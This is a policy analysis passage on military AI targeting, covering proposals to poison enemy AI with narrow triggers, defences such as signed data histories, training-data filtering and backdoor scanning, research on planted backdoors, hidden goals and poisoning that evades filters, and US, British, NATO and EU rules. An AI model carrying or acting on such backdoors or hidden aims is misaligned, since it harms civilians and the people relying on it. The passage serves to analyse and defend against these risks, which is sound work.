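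Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, advocates poisoning. In a Lieber Institute article, Conti argues that it could weaken an enemy's AI without direct confrontation, and that US law already provides a procedure, since covert action requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Conti proposes that the US voluntarily apply wartime principles in peacetime by attacking only military systems and designing triggers that work only in narrow military situations. Conti concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide, but holds that protecting national security and American troops justifies it.

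Samuel White of the National University of Singapore argues for restraint in data poisoning in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Civilian and military developers share and reuse data, so poison meant for a targeting system could reach a hospital or a relief agency, and it may be impossible to remove from a trained model. White looks for a legal basis for restraint in the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that keeps people under the protection of basic principles of humanity where no specific rule covers them. But White acknowledges that most lawyers apply the clause only in armed conflict, and that it would not supply detailed rules.

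White's objection is much stronger against some methods than others. A state that plants documents on the public web can't know who will train on them, so it can't credibly promise to spare civilians. An agent who puts a narrow backdoor into a model that only an army uses could come much closer to keeping that promise. Conti thinks a compromised engineer would also give the best chance of success, though at the highest risk.

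Even a careful data-poisoning operation could make it harder to establish responsibility later. Conti warns that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States. Kwik points out that the owner is also likely to be the only party able to examine the system properly. Once states are known to poison each other's models, an army that bombed a school because of its own outdated records can claim that an enemy corrupted the data, and outsiders may have no way to check.

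## Safeguards in data, systems and staff work

An army that kept a reliable history of its target records could show whether an enemy had altered a record or its own staff had failed to update it. Armed forces and civil agencies can also add safeguards to their models, displays and staff procedures. Most safeguards work against one kind of error and do little about others. Some are well supported by tests, while others are still only recommendations.

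### Signed histories

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends keeping a signed provenance log for all data that AI systems use. A program computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Whoever creates or edits the record signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Users can add entries to the log but can't delete or overwrite them. An intruder who changes "grain store" to "ammunition store" must also steal somebody's secret key, or the record will fail the check.

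A valid signature proves who supplied the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. The signature on the ten-year-old record of an ammunition store would still be valid, because an honest officer signed it when it was correct. An officer can also sign a report without knowing that its source is a forgery. According to the agencies, content credentials (signed details of origin and editing that a creator attaches to a photograph) can't by themselves show whether the picture is "true".

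The mathematics behind signatures is well tested, so the weak points are usually stolen keys and careless signing. Hashes also block a cheap attack on image collections. Many collections are only lists of web addresses, and someone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. According to the NSA, controlling enough of a collection to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the replacement won't match it. Hashes don't help with freshly collected web pages, which have no trusted original to compare with.

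Staff can also use a log to check whether two records come from the same report. If an informant turns out to have lied, they can use it to find every entry that relied on that informant.

### Permission to change a record

Access controls limit who can alter data. A stricter version requires two people to approve each change, so one stolen account or disloyal employee is not enough to alter the data, but this doesn't help if both people believe the same forged report.

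Tight controls can also stop people from correcting errors. The analyst who noticed the change at the Minab school, for example, had no direct way to correct the entry. A better design would let any analyst attach a warning but require two people to change a building's category. A warning should trigger a review rather than remove the target automatically, because an enemy with a stolen account could otherwise protect real depots by attaching false warnings.

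Secrecy about plans does similar harm. Cohen reports that during the Iran war the Pentagon and Central Command (Centcom) restricted even basic planning details that the services normally share. One source complained that the restrictions stop the services from covering each other's weaknesses.

### Expiry dates and automatic comparison

The Minab records reportedly carried age warnings that commanders could bypass. An expiry date would be stricter because the software would block any target with an expired record until someone had rechecked the target and attached new evidence. If new evidence were not required, staff could fall into renewing records without checking them.

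How long a site's record should remain valid before it is rechecked depends on how quickly sites change use. If 2% change each year, a record should expire after about two and a half years to keep its chance of being wrong below 5%. If 10% change, it should expire after six months. For a list of 10,000 sites, with each check taking two hours, the longer interval needs about five full-time analysts and the shorter one about 24. These figures are illustrative, and there seems to be no public trial of expiry dates on a target list.

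Expiry dates don't catch new false entries and may even make them more credible, because a record that an intruder created yesterday looks more current than a genuine one from last year.

Software can also compare each record with maps, business listings and recent images, and flag conflicts. Since Minab, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets.

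This would probably have helped at Minab, where the school had a website. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so other tools that use them will keep receiving the old label until a person updates the entry. Some defence officials still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors, and public accounts of the changes give no error rates. An opponent can also exploit the comparison by listing a depot as a school on public maps.

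### Data from the battlefield

A model trained on last year's images may fail against this year's camouflage. Armed forces can reduce this problem, known as distribution shift, by collecting data in combat and retraining the model on it. For example, flight logs from a drone that lost contact because of jamming can help its makers build one that copes better.

A company often holds these logs. In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) reviewed the policies of eight Western countries and NATO. All recognised the value of battlefield data, but only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies that gave them some control over it. Germany's policy applied to a single combat aircraft programme. Only the United States had a policy of using the data to improve AI, and disputes over intellectual property undermined that policy.

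Kot and colleagues call battlefield data an artificial "club good" because many developers can use the same flight log, but whoever holds it can shut others out. They argue that defence ministries should manage the club and decide who gets access, instead of leaving this to suppliers. Their argument about ownership is sensible, but it rests on a review of policies, not on a comparison of models trained with and without shared data. Sharing also carries a risk, because the enemy controls much of what appears on a battlefield. If an opponent stages scenes for one drone's camera, the footage could end up in every member's training data.

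### Filtering what a model learns from

Developers try to remove planted documents before training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper on protecting the AI systems that the US government uses, shows why even a very accurate filter can fail. Suppose 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, and the filter catches 99.9% of planted documents. An attacker who plants 250,000 documents can then expect 250 to get through. Those 250,000 documents would make up about 0.0003% of the text for a model that learns from 100 trillion tokens, and the Pravda network published 14 times as many articles in 2024.

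The filter still forces an attacker to plant a thousand times as many documents, and 250,000 documents with the same odd phrase are easier to notice than 250. But a filter also throws out good text. If it wrongly discards 1% of those 100 trillion tokens, the model loses a trillion tokens.

Some poisoned data contain no signs that a filter could recognise. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter failed to identify the poisoned examples even when its instructions described exactly how the attack worked. Other researchers have planted backdoors using data that included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The model generalised to both from related examples. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of data.

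In their guidance, the agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Adding clean data may work against false facts, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it does little against a backdoor with a made-up trigger.

According to the guidance, a gradual loss of accuracy suggests that the world has changed, and an abrupt loss suggests poisoning. This rule of thumb could easily mislead in war, because a snowfall can cut a detector's accuracy overnight, and a backdoor does not affect accuracy until someone uses the trigger.

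### Training models to resist attack

Engineers can limit the effect of poisoned examples by dividing the training data into separate groups, training a model on each, and using the majority result. Each false image can then affect only one model. If 70 of 100 models classify an image as a lorry and 30 as a launcher, an attacker needs at least 20 false images, in 20 different groups, to overturn the result. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi tested this method in 2021 on a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures. For at least half of the test pictures, they could guarantee that nine inserted images would not change the answer. Nine is very few, and each model is less accurate because it is trained on less data. But the guarantee holds whatever the nine images contain, and no filter provides that assurance.

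Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to evasion. Engineers alter the training images in the most damaging way they can find, keep the correct labels, and train the model on the results. In a 2018 paper, Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured the effect on small pictures in which an attacker could change every pixel slightly. Under attack, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 95% to about 4%, while the adversarially trained model's fell from 87% to 46%. By 2024 the best models were about 74% accurate under attack on a similar test.

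These figures apply only to the kind of change the engineers planned for. A printed patch needs a different defence, which covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the answer changes. One such method, PatchCleanser, classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly and guaranteed a correct answer for 62% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Neither method would help much against a plywood launcher or a Marine under a cardboard box, since these are new objects, not small alterations of familiar ones.

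### Searching a model for backdoors

Testers can examine a model from outside, by asking it questions, or from inside, by studying its internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne consider outside testing inadequate for national security. In a 2025 exercise that supports this view, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A backdoor would probably be harder to find than this aim, which affected the model's behaviour without any trigger.

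In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a simple detector that used a model's internal activity identified almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act. A similar monitor could run while analysts use the system. However, the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a skilled attacker would try to hide the internal signs. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs also show that for some models no feasible search would find the backdoor.

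A less demanding check guards against substitution, in which an attacker replaces a tested model with a poisoned copy. The army records a hash of the approved model and regularly compares it with the hash of the model in service. Banerjee and Aarne think this is the most promising defence against substitution. A match shows only that the model is the one the army tested, not that the tested model was clean. The check is also much harder to use during training, when the model changes constantly.

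The paper also suggests buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. This should help if a disloyal engineer has corrupted one company's model. It would help less against documents planted on the public web, since every company may have collected them. The suggestion is untested, and the paper describes all its main approaches as significantly underdeveloped.

Any of these defences can look better than it is if the testers don't try hard enough to break it. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences for language models, including some against instructions hidden in documents. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defence, most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask whether the people who tested a defence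 knew how it worked.

### Outputs that show their evidence

A display can separate the claims that a summary combines. For the warehouse, it could list the drone image, the ten-year-old record and the grain driver's post, each with its own date. The record's date should be when someone last checked that the building was military, not when the record was last edited. Otherwise, updating the coordinates can make an old label look current.

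This helps most against stale records and claims with only one source. It doesn't expose a forgery with a plausible date and origin, and users can ignore it. The experiments on explanations and confidence displays described earlier had mixed results. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend keeping readable logs of how a system reached each output. Such logs would help investigators after a mistake, but the memo cites no test of whether they prevent mistakes.

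A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that a photograph classifier could keep its error rate to 2% by answering for just under 60% of the pictures, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. That error rate isn't guaranteed under distribution shift or against good decoys. A simpler rule would have the system decline whenever a record has expired or its sources conflict, however high the system's confidence.

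### Vetting and a second analyst

Compulsory vetting of every planned target could catch both stale and false records, but only if the reviewer looks for new evidence instead of rereading the file. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), US senators asked the Pentagon in July 2026 for a concrete plan to prevent another strike like the one at Minab, and compulsory vetting would be an obvious part of such a plan. Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further, recommending that a person carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage and that a named individual be accountable for each engagement, but they offer no test results.

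The second analyst should see the images and reports but not the software's output or the first analyst's conclusion. Otherwise the second opinion may only repeat the first one's error, as can happen when two systems share a source. The second analyst should also get an open question, such as "What is this building used for?", rather than "Is this a depot?"

Evidence for blind review comes from other fields. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had previously judged to match, but told them the prints came from a famous misidentification. Four of the five changed their judgment. The group was tiny, but the experiment shows that experts can judge the same evidence differently when they expect a particular answer. Blind review still fails if both analysts see the same convincing decoy.

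Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. Cohen reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's director lost the job after the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked to protect civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant may help the remaining staff read faster, but it can't replace staff whose job is to raise objections.

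Training could make all these checks work better, though the experiments described earlier don't prove that it would. Even a one-day course for Maven's 100,000 users would take about 450 person-years.

### One record, three ways to be wrong

Suppose a target database lists a grain warehouse as an ammunition store. The entry could be out of date because the army sold the building years ago. An intruder could have changed the category last week, hoping the database's users would waste missiles and kill civilians. Or a clerk could have relied on a forged delivery order that the enemy left in an abandoned command post.

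| Safeguard | Stale entry | Intruder's change | Forged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed history | Passes it | Stops it unless the intruder has a key | Passes it |
| Two-person approval | Passes it | Stops it unless the intruder controls two accounts | Probably passes it |
| Expiry date | Stops it until someone checks | Passes it as new | Passes it as new |
| Comparison with maps and images | Likely to flag it | Likely to flag it | Likely to flag it |
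| Display of source and date | Shows its age | May show that no report supports it | Shows that it rests on one document |
| Vetting with new evidence | Likely to stop it | Likely to stop it | Likely to stop it |

Filtering, robust training and backdoor scanning don't appear in the table because they protect the model, and here the model could be working correctly. The enemy can also defeat the comparison and weaken the vetting by parking plywood launchers in the yard, because a recent image would then seem to confirm the entry, however the error arose. An analyst would have to look for activity that real launchers wouldn't explain, such as grain lorries arriving every morning.

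### Time, staff and the case for more automation

Careful checking limits how many targets an army can attack. CSIS says the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war were a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. GZERO Media (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that language models have raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Checking 5,000 targets a day would take 1,250 analysts working eight-hour shifts if each check took two hours, but only four if each took the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described for Lavender.

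Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army could prevent this by approving only as many targets a day as its analysts can properly check, however many the software proposes. A day's delay usually does little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. The rule would need an exception for urgent threats, such as a launcher about to fire, and commanders might be tempted to call too many targets urgent.

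Automation can also reduce the time needed for checking. Suppose about 130 of 1,000 seven-year-old records are wrong, and software that compares the records with recent images and public listings flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Analysts then examine 191 records instead of 1,000, which takes about 380 hours instead of 2,000. If they resolve every flag correctly, the number of wrong records falls from 130 to 26. An army that would otherwise check nothing should use the software, but one that has time to check every record would be giving up some safety for speed, because nobody would look at the remaining 26.

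Field evidence doesn't yet show that Maven protects civilians, although Palantir now promotes its focus on civilian protection (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia, where its image recognition reportedly arrived in December 2017. Between the two years before its arrival and the two years after, alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per 100 strikes rose from about 39 to 52, so the larger number of strikes doesn't fully explain the additional deaths.

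But these figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest.

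## Laws, military policy and outside oversight

A safeguard does little for civilians if busy staff can skip it, which is the main reason to make it a rule. But some rules are much easier to check than others. Suppose an army tells its officers to use "appropriate judgement" before approving the grain warehouse as a target. After the strike, an officer who spent an hour on the file and one who spent 20 seconds can both claim to have complied. Now suppose that nobody may approve the target until someone has compared the record with a photograph less than 90 days old, and that the software stores the photograph and the checker's name. An inspector could confirm in minutes whether officers had complied. Plywood launchers could still pass this check, but investigators could at least see the photograph the checker used.

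In late 2026 most rules on military AI are closer to the first kind, and several of them don't cover decision support at all.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this requirement has lacked a clear definition. The directive is firmer about testing. Weapons that choose their own targets generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Designers must also guard against various causes of failure, including spoofing and decoys.

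But the directive covers weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further help once someone has activated it. Maven proposes targets for a person to choose among, so it doesn't need the senior approval that a drone choosing its own targets would, even if it shows a tired officer a thousand buildings. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has played an active role in armed drone operations.

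CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. This would cover the software that ranks targets, but it could also cover almost everything else a headquarters uses, including maps and spreadsheets. Officials who had to review all of that might not review any of it well. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing directive, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

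On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the latest public version still appears to be the one from 2023. The memorandum is addressed to the heads of the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon, so it reaches agencies that the directive does not.

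The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum aims to speed up AI adoption while making sure that systems in use are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that the memorandum is also meant to protect the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The dispute is hard to judge from the wording alone, because "robust" could mean that a detector still finds 80% of tanks when the other side uses camouflage, or only that the software rarely crashes, and the agencies will decide which meaning applies.

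The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, puts speed first. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test the installed version on old intelligence cases, and a tester who finds a serious fault in the fourth week will be under pressure to approve the model.

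### Proposals in Congress

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that senators tried to set firmer rules by introducing six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill took up many of their ideas. Its section 1647 covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. According to Liang, systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. Testers would have to test them in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, staff would learn to question and override outputs, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses.

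The record-keeping requirement is the most useful of these because it would let an investigator check claims about how a target got on the list. The repository, however, might never include the Minab case, the worst targeting error of the war. If people overrode a correct warning in that case, as CNN's sources say, staff could truthfully report that no system had failed.

The House would instead have told the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Clark argues that people with many kinds of expertise check one another on a conventional planning staff, whereas nobody can easily see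 how an AI system weighed the same factors. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, also wants oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. The House text covers decision support more clearly than the Senate's, but Liang notes that it is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

Some of the separate bills contained sharper tests:

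| Sponsor | Provision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | An autonomous weapon could get a waiver only if its error rate were no higher than a trained operator's | Covers weapons, not decision support |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Uncertain or anomalous outputs would go to a person for further review | A good decoy produces a confident output |
| Adam Schiff | A named commander would answer for each engagement or class of engagements | One name could cover hundreds of strikes |
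| Mark Kelly | The Pentagon would have to keep records of targeting decisions | Outsiders may never see them |

Slotkin's test comes closest to a verifiable standard, but it would take work to apply. If trained operators make mistakes in 2% of cases, testers would need about 150 cases in a row without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a machine does better. Those cases would also have to resemble the war the army uses it in. The Senate's defence bill adopted Slotkin's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement but removed the waiver option. That makes the ban stricter, but it presumably also removed the comparison of error rates, which was a condition of the waiver.

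None of the proposals limits how many targets an officer may approve in a day, or requires a minimum time for each. Just Security cites Airwars' count of 17,000 targets in 40 days of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, and suggests that legislators find ways to build safeguards into campaigns that fast. It also criticises the Senate bills for not requiring reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The bills also concentrate on the law of armed conflict, although US forces have killed more than 200 people in the Caribbean and Pacific on suspicion of smuggling drugs, outside any armed conflict.

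Congress's best-known hearing on the subject came after these bills, so it didn't lead to them. The hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), took place on 16 September 2026 with five witnesses. The commission is a bipartisan House body that promotes human rights and is separate from the committees that write defence law. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. Oliverio reported that they told members human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon, so members couldn't ask defence officials how long officers spend on each target.

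The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the two chambers' defence bills on 8 December. U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for software that monitors the security of AI systems' data and a section on the availability of the Pentagon testing office's annual reports. Negotiators were free to change or drop the June provisions on targeting, so those provisions show what each chamber was willing to propose, not what the Pentagon must do.

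Even a strong testing rule works only if there are people to do the testing. The Senate text relied on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and Liang reports that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

### British, NATO and international rules

Britain's main policy on military AI, JSP 936, has applied throughout its armed forces since November 2024, including to software that only advises. It covers data quality and how people and AI work together, and it makes senior officers responsible for projects' compliance. This is a better starting point than a directive on weapons, because nobody has to decide first whether a target list is a weapon. But JSP 936 is an internal instruction, so a family whose house was bombed because of an old record couldn't enforce it in court. The officials who check compliance also work for the ministry that wants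 the system.

The six AI principles that NATO allies adopted in 2021 also apply to decision support. They call for AI that is lawful, accountable, explainable and traceable, reliable, governable, and developed with steps to reduce bias. Each ally decides for itself what the principles require, and members face no penalty for falling short.

More than 50 states, but not China or Russia, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should train staff to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, and should use data sources and methods that their own defence personnel can audit. It addresses both bad data and misread outputs, which few other international texts do. But it isn't legally binding, and other governments have little reason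 to trust an audit by a ministry's own staff.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, aim for firmer rules. The negotiators' draft of May 2025 addressed automation bias and called for human judgement and control suited to the context. Like the US directive, however, it concerned weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention. Negotiators have struggled to agree even on these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Adding decision-support systems might make agreement even less likely. But a treaty that leaves them out could ban a machine that fires on its own without covering one whose recommendations an officer approves every 20 seconds.

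Human rights groups have started to address military and civilian government uses of AI together. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on the organisation's work on autonomous weapons, on Israel's automated tools in Gaza, and on AI in policing, migration and public services.

### The EU's civil rules and the military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed legal requirements for data and human oversight, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civil uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, training data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must take measures against data poisoning. People who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits and stay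 alert to automation bias. In many cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, but governments can waive this requirement for police and border control.

National authorities can demand a developer's documents and data sets to verify much of this. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions. As a result, there is no record yet of how well the duties work.

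The exclusion depends on how a government uses a system. If an army lends its face-matching tool to the police, the act covers the police use. Governments defend the exclusion by arguing that defence is a national responsibility and that inspections could expose secrets. An inspector with a security clearance could examine a data set without publishing it, which weakens the second argument. A larger problem is that the act covers only AI, so it probably would not cover Robodebt's simple averaging.

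US civil agencies have similar but weaker rules. In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies can grant themselves waivers, and national security systems are exempt.

The table sets out how far each rule reaches and what somebody could check.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it cover decision support? | What could someone verify? |
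|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | All armed forces | Yes | Little, because it doesn't specify a record |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Mostly not | Test results and approvals, inside the Pentagon |
| Senate proposal of June 2026 | The Pentagon, if it became law | Yes, for targeting | Target-selection records and incident reports |
| JSP 936 | British defence | Yes | Project records, inside the ministry |
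| NATO principles | Allies, by political commitment | Yes | Very little |
| 2023 declaration | States that endorsed it, voluntarily | Yes | Data and methods, by a state's own staff |
| EU AI Act | Civil developers and users | Yes | Documents and data, by national authorities |

### The US programme to reduce civilian harm

A rule also needs staff to carry it out, as the recent history of American civilian protection shows. The investigative newsroom ProPublica traces the US civilian protection programme to a series of disasters. In a single week in March 2017, US strikes killed about 50 people at a mosque in Syria, 40 at a school sheltering displaced families, and more than 100 in a building that collapsed in Mosul. Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review, published in 2019, that some advocacy groups found too narrow. The Kabul drone strike of August 2021 and a New York Times series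 on airstrike deaths led President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, to go further.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. It assigned around 200 people to the work, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. A former adviser put the budget at $7 million, a tiny sum for the Pentagon. Before an operation, the teams mapped where civilians lived and moved, and checked the no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. After a report of harm, they helped find out what had gone wrong and put the lessons into training.

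Early in 2025 the new administration dismantled most of this. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the mission was gone and that most commands had at most one adviser left. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the war in Iran. If each target took two hours to check, ten people could check 1,000 in five weeks, while one person would need almost a year.

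The Center of Excellence still exists because Congress wrote it into law. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the administration had wanted to close the center but needed Congress to change the law. The law did not ensure that anyone at the center would check targets, and according to Wes Bryant, a former senior adviser there, it has no "mission or mandate or budget".

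Critics of the programme say that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a system designed for counterinsurgency would be much use in a war with China, which would be faster and larger in scale. This is a fair objection to slow reviews during a battle, but a much weaker one to checking a no-strike list months before one's own side starts a war.

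The evidence that the programme saved lives is thin. It was fully staffed for only a short time, and the former officials who are confident it would have reduced deaths include people who lost their jobs when it ended. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has no such interest, and he wrote during his confirmation that commanders saw "positive impacts". But the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, found that the military remained slow to compensate victims and that outsiders had difficulty monitoring some of the new policies. The teams were responsible for looking for places like the Minab school, and in February 2026 almost nobody had that job. Whether the teams would have caught the school depends on whether it was on the no-strike list, which remains unknown.

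### What suppliers must accept and prove

Governments can also set rules through contracts, since a company that wants the money will usually accept the terms. In *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026), the Brennan Center says the Pentagon is rapidly spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology, and warns of the danger to lives and civil liberties if oversight doesn't keep up.

The most prominent contract term of 2026 restricts the supplier. Hegseth's January strategy required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum went further, ordering agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The principle has some merit, because voters can remove a government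 but not a company's board. The term doesn't, however, oblige the supplier to prove that its model works, and it might even discourage useful warnings. A company that knows its detector fails in snow would normally want to exclude use in snow from its guarantee, but may now wonder whether that exclusion counts as a limit.

The buyer would learn more from a contract that required the supplier to list its sources of training data, provide a hash of every version, give notice before an update and let the army's testers share the error rates they measure with other government buyers. Congress has taken some steps towards this. The Institute for Law & AI points to provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence act that cover a framework for assessing AI models and security requirements in AI procurement.

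The two largest supplier disputes of late 2026 are about who can influence a model. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models with downloadable weights, which American companies are adopting because they work well and are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record covered the report that month in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

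Downloadable models also have advantages. A user can run one on a closed network, study its internals and keep it unchanged for years, and the developer can't alter it after the download. But the user can't rule out a backdoor from the original training. This seems a good enough reason not to use a model trained by a rival state's companies in a targeting system. It is a weaker reason for a food-delivery company to avoid one, although a contractor that used such a model to write military software could pass on a flaw without knowing it.

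The second dispute was between the Pentagon and an American supplier, Anthropic, which wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had already found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills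 Kramer. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument has a sound technical basis. Whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible test will find, and an army could reasonably fear that a supplier opposed to an operation might interfere with it. But every supplier has this power, including those that took over Anthropic's work, so the case for treating Anthropic as more dangerous has to rest on its willingness to object. A company that states its objections openly in a contract negotiation may be less of a threat than one that hides them. Hashes and controlled updates would reduce the risk of interference after delivery, whoever the supplier is.

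Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's would do much about bad data. Anthropic's two limits concerned weapons that fire without a person and domestic surveillance. An officer approved the strike on the Minab school, so those limits would not have ruled out that use of AI, and the Pentagon's terms would also have allowed it.

### Who can check from outside

Outsiders with different powers see different parts of the process.

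| Who checks | What they can get | What they usually can't get or do |
|---|---|---|
| Government auditors | Classified systems and interviews with staff | Force an agency to act on a recommendation |
| Inspectors general | Internal files and witnesses | Protect themselves from dismissal |
| Legislators | Briefings, testimony and control of budgets | A report that the military keeps back |
| Courts | Evidence from both sides in a case | Secret evidence, or a case from most foreign victims |
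| Journalists and monitoring groups | Witnesses, satellite images and leaks | System logs and target files |

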